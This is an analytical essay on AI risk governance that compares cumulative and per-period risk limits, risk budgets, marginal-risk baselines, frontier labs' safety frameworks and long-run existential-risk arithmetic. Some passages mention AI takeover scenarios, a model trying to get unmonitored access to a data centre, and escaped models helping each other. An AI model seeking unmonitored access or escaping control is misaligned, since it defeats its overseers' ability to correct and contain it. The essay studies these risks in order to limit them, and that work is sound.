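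Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, finds the same pattern in decisions that AI systems make on people's behalf. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose to save one for certain, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But the cautious option looks unreasonable for a designer who programs the system for a hundred such emergencies, because it would save 100 people, while the riskier option would save 150 on average, with well under a 1% chance of saving fewer than 100.

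In another of her cases, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might well stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But if the same choice came up 100,000 times, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

Thoma does not accuse anyone of inconsistency, because one decision is made by a driver facing a single emergency and the other by a designer dealing with thousands. How much caution is reasonable therefore depends on whose decision it is, and she argues that we have to settle whose it is before designing the system.

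Overseeing many AI models is not a reason to worry less about each one. Luck evens out over Thoma's emergencies because they are independent and a bad result in one doesn't stop the others. When a bad result would end the series, the danger is easiest to see over a long series. If each of Samuelson's bets also carried a 1% chance that the colleague would lose everything he owns and could never bet again, the chance of this happening over a hundred bets would be 63%, and no number of $200 wins would reduce it.

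### Does risk already survived count?

Suppose a government gives an AI programme a risk budget of 10%, which caps the chance of catastrophe over the whole programme. The programme has already taken risks totalling 8% without a catastrophe. Its managers now propose a new model with a 3% risk.

Counting from the start, the total would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.97, or 10.8%, which is over budget. Only about 2.2% is left.

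The managers can reply that the 8% risk has passed without a catastrophe, so it can no longer harm anyone. The world now faces a 3% risk in return for whatever benefits the model offers, just as it would if the programme had begun today.

The word "budget" is misleading here because a risk that the world has survived depletes nothing, whereas catching most of a fishing quota leaves fewer fish in the sea. If anything, survival counts in the programme's favour, since it is some evidence that the risk was lower than people feared.

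The argument is hard to fault at any one review, but it applies equally at every review. If the programme gets a fresh 10% allowance each time and uses 8%, nobody ever approves more than 10% and the cap on the total never stops the programme. Yet the total risk reaches 15% after two rounds, 34% after five and 57% after ten.

| Rule at each review | Does it allow the 3% model? | Highest total risk over time |
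|---|---|---|
| At most 10% for the whole programme, past included | No | 10% |
| At most 10% over the next ten years | Yes, if nothing else planned takes it over 10% | No maximum |
| Benefits must outweigh the expected loss | Depends on the benefits | No maximum |

Limiting the risk over the next ten years to 10% in effect limits the yearly rate. The rule stops managers from presenting a long plan one month at a time, but it still allows a risk of about 1.05% a year indefinitely, which adds up to 65% over a century.

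People who think only the future matters therefore have to say that no total is too high in itself. If a 57% risk over ten rounds shocks them, they must either find a round that was not worth its 8% risk or accept all ten. They can still object to a plan for ten rounds before it begins, but only by arguing that some part of it isn't worth doing.

Anyone who defends a binding budget has to explain why one of two identical proposals should be allowed and the other refused. Tarsney finds it implausible that a person may no longer take a small risk to save ten lives only because she has used up her lifetime "moral risk budget" on earlier rescues. Similarly, a developer that had already used 8% could not build the 3% model, while a newcomer with its own budget could.

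For a catastrophe that would strike everyone, the whole world could share one risk budget instead of each developer having its own. The newcomer and the experienced developer would then get the same answer. However, the newcomer would lose its chance because of risks that other companies took, which Huemer found objectionable in the case of juries. That seems easier to defend here, since the same people are at risk whichever company builds the model. But a shared budget still does not explain why a risk that those people have survived should count against the next one.

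### Would a commitment made in advance help?

One answer is that past risk matters only because of a policy the government chose before taking that risk. At the start, it can choose between stopping at 10% and judging each proposal afresh, which could easily lead to 57%. If it finds 57% unacceptable, it has a good reason to choose the first policy. When the 3% proposal arrives, the reason to refuse it is that allowing it would mean following the policy the government rejected.

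Someone who weighs expected losses gains nothing from such a commitment, provided they trust whoever will carry out the reviews. Suppose the next model has a benefit b and a probability p of causing a loss L. At the review, it is worth building if b is greater than pL. At the start of the programme, there is only a 92% chance that the review will ever take place, so the benefit and the expected loss are both multiplied by 0.92. This doesn't change which is larger, so any model worth building at the review was already worth planning for at the start.

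A commitment therefore helps two groups of people. The first group cares about the total risk itself, like Tenenbaum's cyclist, who accepts any one ride but not ten years of them. The next step always looks acceptable alone, so they will be tempted at every review, and without a commitment they will end up running a total risk they never wanted. The second group would be content to weigh each step on its merits but doubts that the reviewers will do so honestly. By the time a programme has used 8% of its budget, it has staff, investors and customers who want it to continue, and they may underestimate the next risk as a result.

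The commitment has to hold after the review, though, and a government that can make a rule can usually repeal it. The commitment also has to allow for new evidence. If researchers find that the next model carries a risk of 1% instead of 3%, building it keeps to the commitment because the risk fits within the remaining 2.2%. But raising the cap to 13% because nothing has gone wrong yet would break the commitment.

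Keeping a commitment can still turn out badly. The 3% model might be the one that would prevent a pandemic, and the government would have to refuse it even if everyone affected now preferred to take the risk. An exception for such cases would be reasonable, but the managers of every later model would have a reason to claim it. How strict the commitment should be depends on whether the government is more likely to reject a model that is worth its risk or to approve a long series of models that are not.

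## Do limits set per model or per month hold down the total?

A rule for AI can cap the total risk directly, or it can cap the risk per month or per model and let the total depend on the number of months or models. One of the few numerical proposals limits the risk per month, although it started from a total.

### One per cent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Setting a maximum level of risk is one of four ways it describes for the US government to slow the development of the most capable models. The government could also order a temporary pause, reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or stop companies from using their newest models for AI research. To enforce a risk limit, outside assessors with the same access as employees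 would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

The limit comes from the same example Gan used, an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of AI takeover at full speed. The group assumes that three companies are at the frontier and that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these figures and gives them only as an illustration.

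If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, the total risk over 17 months, or 51 company-months, is 1 − 0.99^51, which is 40%. If the danger lasted only a year, the total would be 30%.

Seventeen months is close to the length of the takeoff at full speed, but the limit is meant to make the takeoff last longer. The group thinks the United States has room to slow down by about a year. That would stretch the takeoff to 30 months, or 90 company-months, and at 1% each the total risk would be 60%. Keeping it to 40% would take a limit of about 0.57% a month. This is a rough example, so the exact figure matters less than the direction of the error. The more a monthly limit slows companies down, the more months they have in which to take the risk it allows, so the total permitted risk rises.

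The total also rises with the number of companies. Five companies, each at 1% a month, would bring the 17-month total to 57% without any of them breaking the rule.

Because the early months of the takeoff are probably safer than the later ones, the group would set the monthly maximum above the average. This suits a risk that grows over time, but it allows an even higher total. With a maximum of 2% a month, three companies that each used all of it for 17 months would together run a 64% risk.

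The AI Futures Project itself describes 1% a month as enormously high. It compares the figure with the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and a takeover would be much worse than a plane crash. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. Yet the group thinks keeping the risk even that low might be extremely hard while AI is changing so quickly. Companies might need plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre.

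The risk is also hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a risk report based on access that companies gave it voluntarily, but the report contains no numerical estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible. That might be when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or much later. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could misuse a judgement that nobody can check.

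Experience might not reveal a mistake in time. If the assessors believed the risk was 1% a month but it was really 3%, the total risk over 51 company-months would be 79%, leaving a 21% chance of getting through all of them safely. Until a catastrophe happened, the record would look the same as if the assessors were right.

Despite these doubts, the group considers a well-run risk limit the best of its four options. Unlike a limit on computing power, which slows every company equally, a risk limit rewards a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the group worries that companies would concentrate on keeping near-term risk low and neglect research whose benefits come later.

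### Why going slowly is not enough

That research determines whether companies can meet a monthly limit at all. Gan considers a government that makes two promises about the same 18-month takeoff. It promises to keep the combined hazard rate of all three companies at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot catch up.

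Slowing down does not reduce the state hazard. In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, if nobody had learned how to make it safer. Companies will exceed the ceiling when they reach this model, however slowly they get there, unless they have already learned how to cut its hazard by a factor of about 57.

If the companies devote all their computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 months. They have 30, the original 18 plus the extra 12. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the learning takes more than 34 months and no plan can keep both promises.

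One plan that can work is for the companies to do only safety research for a year, then follow the original full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so work that would have taken half of their computing power takes only an eighth a year later, and they use the rest to keep making models safer. This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% for the scenario at full speed. If the research is as productive as assumed, the total risk is 2%.

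Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. With a milder version that has 7.5 months of learning, they would lose 4.1%, but this version requires research to be as productive as assumed and even then leaves an 8% risk.

These results also assume that the companies obey, that regulators can measure the hazard, that computing power keeps growing and that the danger ends with the takeoff. Most importantly, they assume that what researchers learn from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, learning first would keep both promises only if research were more productive than Gan assumes.

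The low total comes mostly from the year of research. Gan calculates that the ceiling and the deadline alone would allow a total risk of 77%, slightly more than at full speed with no regulation. Learning first gives a much lower total because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

A ceiling without a deadline can even raise the total risk. Gan also simulates companies that slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, they fall 25 months behind the full-speed schedule, and the total risk is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed because dangerous models stay in use for much longer.

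### Riskier than what?

Because a model's absolute risk is hard to estimate, companies often assess its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline might be a world without modern AI, the company's previous model or the most dangerous model already available.

Suppose a regulator lets each release be up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous model available. The first release can be 1.1 times as risky as today's most dangerous model, the second 1.21 times and the tenth 2.6 times. The rule would stop a company from making that whole increase in one release, but not from making it over ten. If today's most dangerous model remained the baseline permanently, the tenth release could be at most 1.1 times as risky.

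A fixed baseline prevents this drift but does not cap the total. If today's worst model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, ten new models at the fixed limit carry a total risk of 1.1%, and ten at the drifting limit carry 1.7%. The total keeps rising under both rules as companies release more models.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. It warned that with existing AI as the baseline, each model could look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. It recommended that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

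Some companies go further and take their competitors' safeguards into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identified at least six companies whose policies referred to this idea, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, such a company might weaken its own.

There is a reasonable argument for judging a model by how much risk it adds to that from competitors' models. If terrorists can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company that blocks the same requests may protect nobody and still has to pay for the safeguards. Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline.

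The second company's model would add no risk only if terrorists knew about the first model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using the two together. The company would also have to judge a competitor's model from the outside, and even judging its own is hard. For example, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

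The argument is weakest for loss of control, because every additional model that could escape human control adds to the risk, whereas a terrorist may need only one dangerous model. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping and fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also help each other.

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards over time. If every company is allowed to match the least careful one, a single company can lower the standard for all of them. Or each company might add a risk small enough to seem acceptable while nobody tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

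Repeatedly comparing new products with existing ones cannot lower the safety standard if the baseline is good current practice instead of the worst product on the market. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for managing severe risks, but none sets a numerical limit on the total risk from successive models.

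Anthropic comes closest to looking at the total. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company reports every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It describes the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. When Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports in February, it said they would quantify risk across all its deployed models. But it has not named a level of risk at which it would have to stop, and each report covers the models in use at the time, with no running total.

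According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy specified the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its recommendations for the industry unconditionally, because a careful company that paused alone might let the least careful ones set the pace. It commits to following them only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the report.

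OpenAI bases its safeguards on what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm and requires stronger safeguards at levels it calls "High" and "Critical". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That conclusion was about the model's abilities and did not require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

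OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its standard could still fall each time the least careful company lowered its own.

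Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centres on capability levels. The previous version, from September 2025, described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, argues that it improves on the old one but still relies on the company's own judgement.

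Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code leaves each company to define how much risk from a model is acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their protection against theft with that of openly available models. It is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

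Some of the companies' thresholds do have fixed baselines. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models against a world with only the best AI of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline for cyberattacks is a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyberattack threshold has no stated baseline, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Fixed baselines should limit drift in these areas, but they don't limit the number of models.

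Few of the companies' tolerances are precise enough for outsiders to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. These scores predate Anthropic's new policy. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance also makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards, which matters for a danger that grows in small steps.

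Anterola and colleagues try to set common limits for the companies. For some risks, they express the limit as the expected harm that AI adds each year. They can illustrate this calculation for cyberattacks because estimates of existing damage are available, at around $500 billion a year. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to set a number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A defensible number for the risk of an AI takeover is likely to be at least as hard to find as one for biological weapons.

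### A budget for the whole series

A risk budget sets a limit on total risk and divides it into shares. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use the term for dividing the acceptable risk of a single AI system among its data, hardware and models, but a regulator could also divide a budget among successive models. If 20 models are to carry a total risk of no more than 1%, each can have about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A limit of 1% per model would allow a total risk of about 18%.

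| Rule | Total allowed over 5 models | Over 20 models | Over 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% per model | 4.9% | 18% | 39% |
| At most 0.05% per model | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| At most 1% for the whole series | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The share of 0.05% is correct only if there are 20 models. Companies decide how many models to release and whether to call each release a new model or an update. A regulator could avoid arguments about what counts as a new model by subtracting the estimated risk of every release from the budget, whatever its name. A company that wanted to release more models would then have to make each one safer. The regulator would also have to subtract the risk from each month in which people use the models, since a budget for releases alone would leave out the state hazard.

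If several companies share a risk budget, someone has to divide it among them. Letting them draw on it in order of release would reward whoever moved fastest, because a company that waited to do more safety research might find nothing left. Fixed shares remove that incentive but favour existing companies. Companies could perhaps trade their shares, as they do with pollution permits, so that a newcomer with a valuable model could buy part of another company's share.

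Using too much of a risk budget early is a serious danger when the riskiest models come last. In Gan's scenario, a 40% cap on the total risk is a budget of 0.51 in cumulative hazard. At full speed, the companies would use 0.35 of that in the first fifteen months, and the last three months would add another 1.04, more than six times what was left. If the companies stopped introducing new models after fifteen months but kept the existing ones in use, on Gan's assumptions those models would exhaust the budget in about three and a half months, even with the usual amount of safety research. The companies would then have to withdraw models that customers relied on.

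Dividing the budget equally among the months would not solve this. A budget of 0.51 spread over 30 months allows 0.017 a month, which is several times what companies would use in the first months at full speed and far less than they would use in the last. A regulator would do better to save most of the budget for the later models and also set a monthly ceiling, so that no company could use up its share in a few weeks. Gan notes that a budget would limit the total directly but would face the same problem with deadlines as a ceiling does. Companies would still have to learn how to make the final models safe before the deadline.

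When the budget runs out, companies will ask for a new one, and a government that grants another 1% after every 20 models has in effect returned to a limit of 0.05% per model. Competition makes renewal more likely. The AI Futures Project would allow the government to relax its monthly limit if China sped up, which might be wise, but the total risk would then depend on what China did. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment because of what competitors might do, before the situation it feared had arisen.

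Assessors would also need to estimate risk more precisely to enforce a budget than a loose monthly limit. They would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 500. If they consistently mistook 1 in 500 for 1 in 2,000, 20 models would carry a total risk of about 4% instead of 1%. Comparing a new model with an earlier one is easier. A regulator could compare each model with a fixed baseline to catch those that are clearly more dangerous, and keep a running total, however rough, to decide when to end the series.

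## Can any risk be acceptable over all time?

A budget for 20 models covers only those models, and the danger may continue after the last of them. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so some philosophers want to limit the total risk over humanity's whole future. Toby Ord proposed this in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security*, a summary of that part of the book, quotes his call for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", with a share for each generation.

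No policy could keep to such a budget if the total risk always reached 100% in the end.

### When survival for ever is possible

To survive for ever, humanity has to survive every period, so its chance of doing so is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… Even though every factor is below one, the product stays above zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite and no single period's risk is 100%. If the sum grows without limit, the product falls to zero. The formula for cumulative hazard gives the same result, since e^(−H) reaches zero only if H is infinite.

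The table compares three futures that all begin with a 10% risk of extinction this century.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | 74% | 59% | 37% | 19% | 0 |
| Halves each century (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

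A constant risk of extinction makes extinction certain eventually, and a lower constant risk only delays it. Ord notes that at a risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% as long as it has already survived.

If the risk falls as 1/t, extinction is still certain, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms and the eight after that. But the chance of survival falls slowly, by about 7% each time the elapsed time doubles. It drops below 1% only after about 5 × 10^21 years, hundreds of billions of times the present age of the universe.

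If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the risks add up to only 20% over all time. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures such a future by its "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would be as dangerous as the whole endless series. Measured in centuries, a future whose hazard rate halves every century is as dangerous as two centuries at the starting rate, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9², or 81%. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century. This is about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1% and leaves a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

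Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the risk falls towards zero fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an example in which safeguards improve with the square of time while new technology makes the dangers grow. If the dangers grow as the square root of time, the total hazard over all time, H, is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is 14%. If they grow as time to the power 1.5, the chance is zero, even though the hazard rate still falls every year.

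A finite sum does not guarantee good odds of survival either. If the hazard rate falls as 1/t^1.01, a future that begins with a 10% risk this century has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting for ever.

### Could the risk really fall like that?

Species do not necessarily become safer as they age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a way to check this by plotting how many species in a group survive to each age. If the extinction rate is constant, the plot is a straight line when only the number of species is on a logarithmic scale. If the rate falls as 1/t, where t is the species' age, the plot is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Even-toed hoofed mammals, which include deer and pigs, fit the constant rate. People will probably have to act to make humanity safer over time.

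Eubanks shows that adding backups at a steady pace can give data a chance of lasting for ever. Suppose someone keeps data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive in a separate place every year, and replaces any that fail. The chance of losing all the drives in the same year halves each year, so the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is any constant chance of losing every drive at once, for instance to a comet, the data will eventually be lost. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity in the same way, though only against dangers that could not reach them all.

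Ord gives reasons why the risk might keep falling even if effort stays constant. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would lower the risk in many later centuries as well as this one, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

Judging risk literally "for ever" is too strict, because natural disasters would eventually end humanity anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, and they leave this natural risk out of their model. Over a finite period, even a constant yearly risk can be low enough to accept. According to the summary of Ord's book, if the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1% by then.

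### Thorstad's case against the all-time total

Thorstad argues that people should study period risk instead of cumulative risk in the 2023 working paper on three mistakes, which the Global Priorities Institute lists as forthcoming in *Ethics*. The argument begins with Bostrom's calculation that if Earth can support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by 10^−8 (one-millionth of one percentage point) would save 10^8 lives on average. The calculation works only if the cut is to cumulative risk over the whole billion years.

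A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk r is the same in every century, a survival chance of 10^−8 requires (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8, which gives r ≈ 1.8 × 10^−6. The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^−6, which would make the survival chance about 10^−7. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because either figure is around 100,000 times lower than common estimates of the risk this century.

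The billion-year total is also a poor way to compare the rates that people argue about. A risk of 20% a century and a risk of 0.001% a century each leave humanity less than a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving a billion years. Yet humanity would last about 500 years on average at 20%, and about ten million years at 0.001%.

Thorstad's other reason is that people today have little control over the distant centuries that make up most of the total. This is a good reason not to credit people with lowering the risk in every future century, but a weaker reason to ignore later centuries when judging a decision that would make them more dangerous, such as releasing something that nobody can take back.

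### How much depends on a small chance of lasting safety?

Ord replied in the online discussion of Thorstad's paper that nobody has to cut the risk per century 100,000-fold for Bostrom's figure to hold, as long as there is a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will fall that far for other reasons. Suppose humanity has a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years if it gets through this century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by 10^−8, exactly the change Bostrom had in mind. The 100,000-fold cut is necessary only if the risk is the same in every century, and Ord sees no reason to assume that.

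Ord cites the nautilus, a shelled sea creature whose family has survived for 500 million years, as evidence that risks comparable to one in a billion a year do occur. But the nautilus stands out among a great many families, most of which have died out. If a thousand families all had the same constant extinction rate, the luckiest would last about seven times as long as the average, so the true rate for the nautilus may be several times higher than an estimate based on its survival. The nautilus also can't create risks for itself by building weapons or AI, as humans can.

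Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (also published as *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*). Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that, after avoiding one catastrophe, it would get there before another struck. Preventing the first catastrophe would then be one hundredth as valuable as it would be if lasting safety were guaranteed. Dividing by a hundred makes little difference when the future could contain, by one estimate, 10^52 people.

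Even a small chance that the risk is very low can account for most of the expected length of the future. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 1% a century, which gives an average of 10,000 years before a catastrophe, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will stay at one in ten million a century, which gives an average of a billion years. The expected length of the future is then about ten million years, although the median is only about 7,000. The 1% chance of the lower risk contributes 99.9% of the expected length.

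The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but nobody has much evidence for the probabilities it uses. *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects to compounding the *Stern Review*'s 0.1% yearly risk of extinction over thousands of years, because this leaves less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. It suggests a 5 to 10% probability that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or settlements in space, will secure humanity's survival in the long run. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay complained similarly that the case for reducing existential risk now depends on some technology removing nearly all the other risks, which many people don't believe will happen.

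Ord himself suggests that it may be better to object to relying on expected values that come mostly from very unlikely futures. A long expected future also would not satisfy a limit on total risk. In the example above, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting even 100,000 years, so the total risk over that time is about 99%.

### What would be a fair share for one generation?

Keeping the total low requires cooperation between generations that will never meet. Thorstad imagines that humanity wants to bring the risk down to one in a million per century, but that the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To bring the average back to one in a million, about 100,000 later generations of a century each would have to run no risk, which would take ten million years.

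The average is a misleading target, though, because a careless generation sets a minimum for the total risk that no amount of later care can reduce. Even if every generation after the present one ran no risk, the total would still be 10%. Meeting the target of one in a million in every generation for a billion years would bring the total to 99.995%.

Thorstad sees several obstacles to cooperation. Keeping risk very low may require large sacrifices, and each generation would suffer only a tiny part of the loss from extinction, because most of the people who would never get to exist belong to later generations. People are also impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can punish a later one for breaking an agreement. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh adds that future people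 cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages.

If a finite risk budget is divided equally over an endless future, each century's share is zero. Even over a billion years, a total risk of 10% would allow each century a risk of only about one in 100 million, and the natural risk alone could be up to ten thousand times higher.

In the discussion with Thorstad, Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a smaller share of the total acceptable risk than the one before. The present generation's share then depends on how fast the shares shrink. If the total is 10% and each century's share is half the one before, this century can use 5% and the century nine centuries later about 0.01%. If each share is only a tenth smaller than the last, those figures are 1% and 0.4%.

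Giving earlier generations larger shares of the risk budget makes sense if safety becomes easier with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will pay more for safety. Later generations should also know more about the dangers. But a generation that writes the rules can easily exaggerate how much better its successors will cope. Ord's own estimate of a one in six risk this century would exceed a 10% budget for all time. Thorstad raises the ethical problem that the constitution would bind people who had no say in it. Those people could also repeal it.

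It is also unclear whom a generation treats unfairly when it takes more than its share of the risk. If the present generation takes a 10% risk and survives, its descendants are no worse off, and if it doesn't survive, they never exist. Leigh explains that on a strict person-affecting view, which counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone, people who never exist can't be harmed. Someone who holds this view could still object to a generation leaving its successors dangers such as weapons or AI models. The total view, which counts the wellbeing of everyone who would have lived, treats extinction as a far greater loss. That is a reason to lower the risk as far as is worthwhile, but it doesn't entitle any generation to a particular share.

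### A limit that every policy breaks

If the risks have no finite sum, no policy can meet an all-time risk limit below 100%. A constant risk of 10% a century makes eventual extinction certain, and so does a constant risk of one in a million a century. Cutting the risk from 10% a century to 1% would extend humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 10,000, but would still fail to meet the limit. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, a temporary change makes no difference to the chance of surviving for ever if that chance is zero with or without it.

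A permanent ban on advanced AI would also break an all-time limit on risk, unless the other dangers eventually faded. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and if they did so often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe. In a newer version of their paper, they conclude that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk is typically above zero.

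If the sum is finite, some policies can pass, but which ones do may depend on the very distant future. Two policies could carry identical risks for a million years, after which the risk keeps falling under one and levels off under the other. The first could pass and the second fail, but no regulator could know which was which.

A regulator could avoid this problem by giving later catastrophes less weight. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, a constant hazard rate r scores r/(r + 0.01) instead of 100%. A yearly risk of 0.1% then scores 9% and a yearly risk of 0.01% scores 1%, so the regulator can set a limit that separates them. But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5%, the score for a yearly risk of 0.1% falls to 2%. Leigh points out that at this rate one person's life today is worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept.

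The *Stern Review* discounted the future because humanity might not be there to enjoy it, which is much easier to defend than caring less about people because they live later. This discounting doesn't lower the cumulative risk, though, because the calculation already allows for the chance that humanity will have died out before a given year and still gives a total of 100%.

Background risk, like a discount rate, can keep a constant yearly AI risk from adding up to certainty over all time. If AI has a constant hazard rate r and other dangers have a constant hazard rate b, the chance that AI ends humanity before anything else does is r/(r + b). With an AI risk of 0.01% a year and a background risk of 0.1%, that is about 9%. A regulator could limit this chance instead of the total risk. But the same AI risk would then seem more acceptable as background risk rose, and a regulator could meet the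 limit by letting other dangers, such as pandemics, grow.

A better approach is to ask how much each choice changes humanity's chance of long-run survival. A new model with a 3% risk of catastrophe and no later effects multiplies that chance by 0.97. An 80% chance becomes 77.6%, and a one-in-a-million chance becomes 0.97 in a million. The proportional loss is 3% either way, so calculating it doesn't require knowing what will happen in distant centuries. The comparison leaves out futures in which extinction is certain anyway, which is a drawback for anyone who also cares how long humanity lasts in them.

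For a choice that affects only the present period, this concedes most of Thorstad's case for period risk, since the proportional loss equals the period risk. The longer view matters when a choice also affects later risks. A technology that adds a 0.1% risk in each of the next thousand centuries would multiply the chance of long-run survival by 0.37, although its risk in the first century is one-thirtieth of the new model's. A choice that made all the later centuries safer could raise that chance.

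## How does the answer change if the dangerous period will end?

Compounding a yearly risk over centuries makes sense only if the danger lasts that long. Many of the people who worry most about existential risk accept the time of perils hypothesis, that this risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

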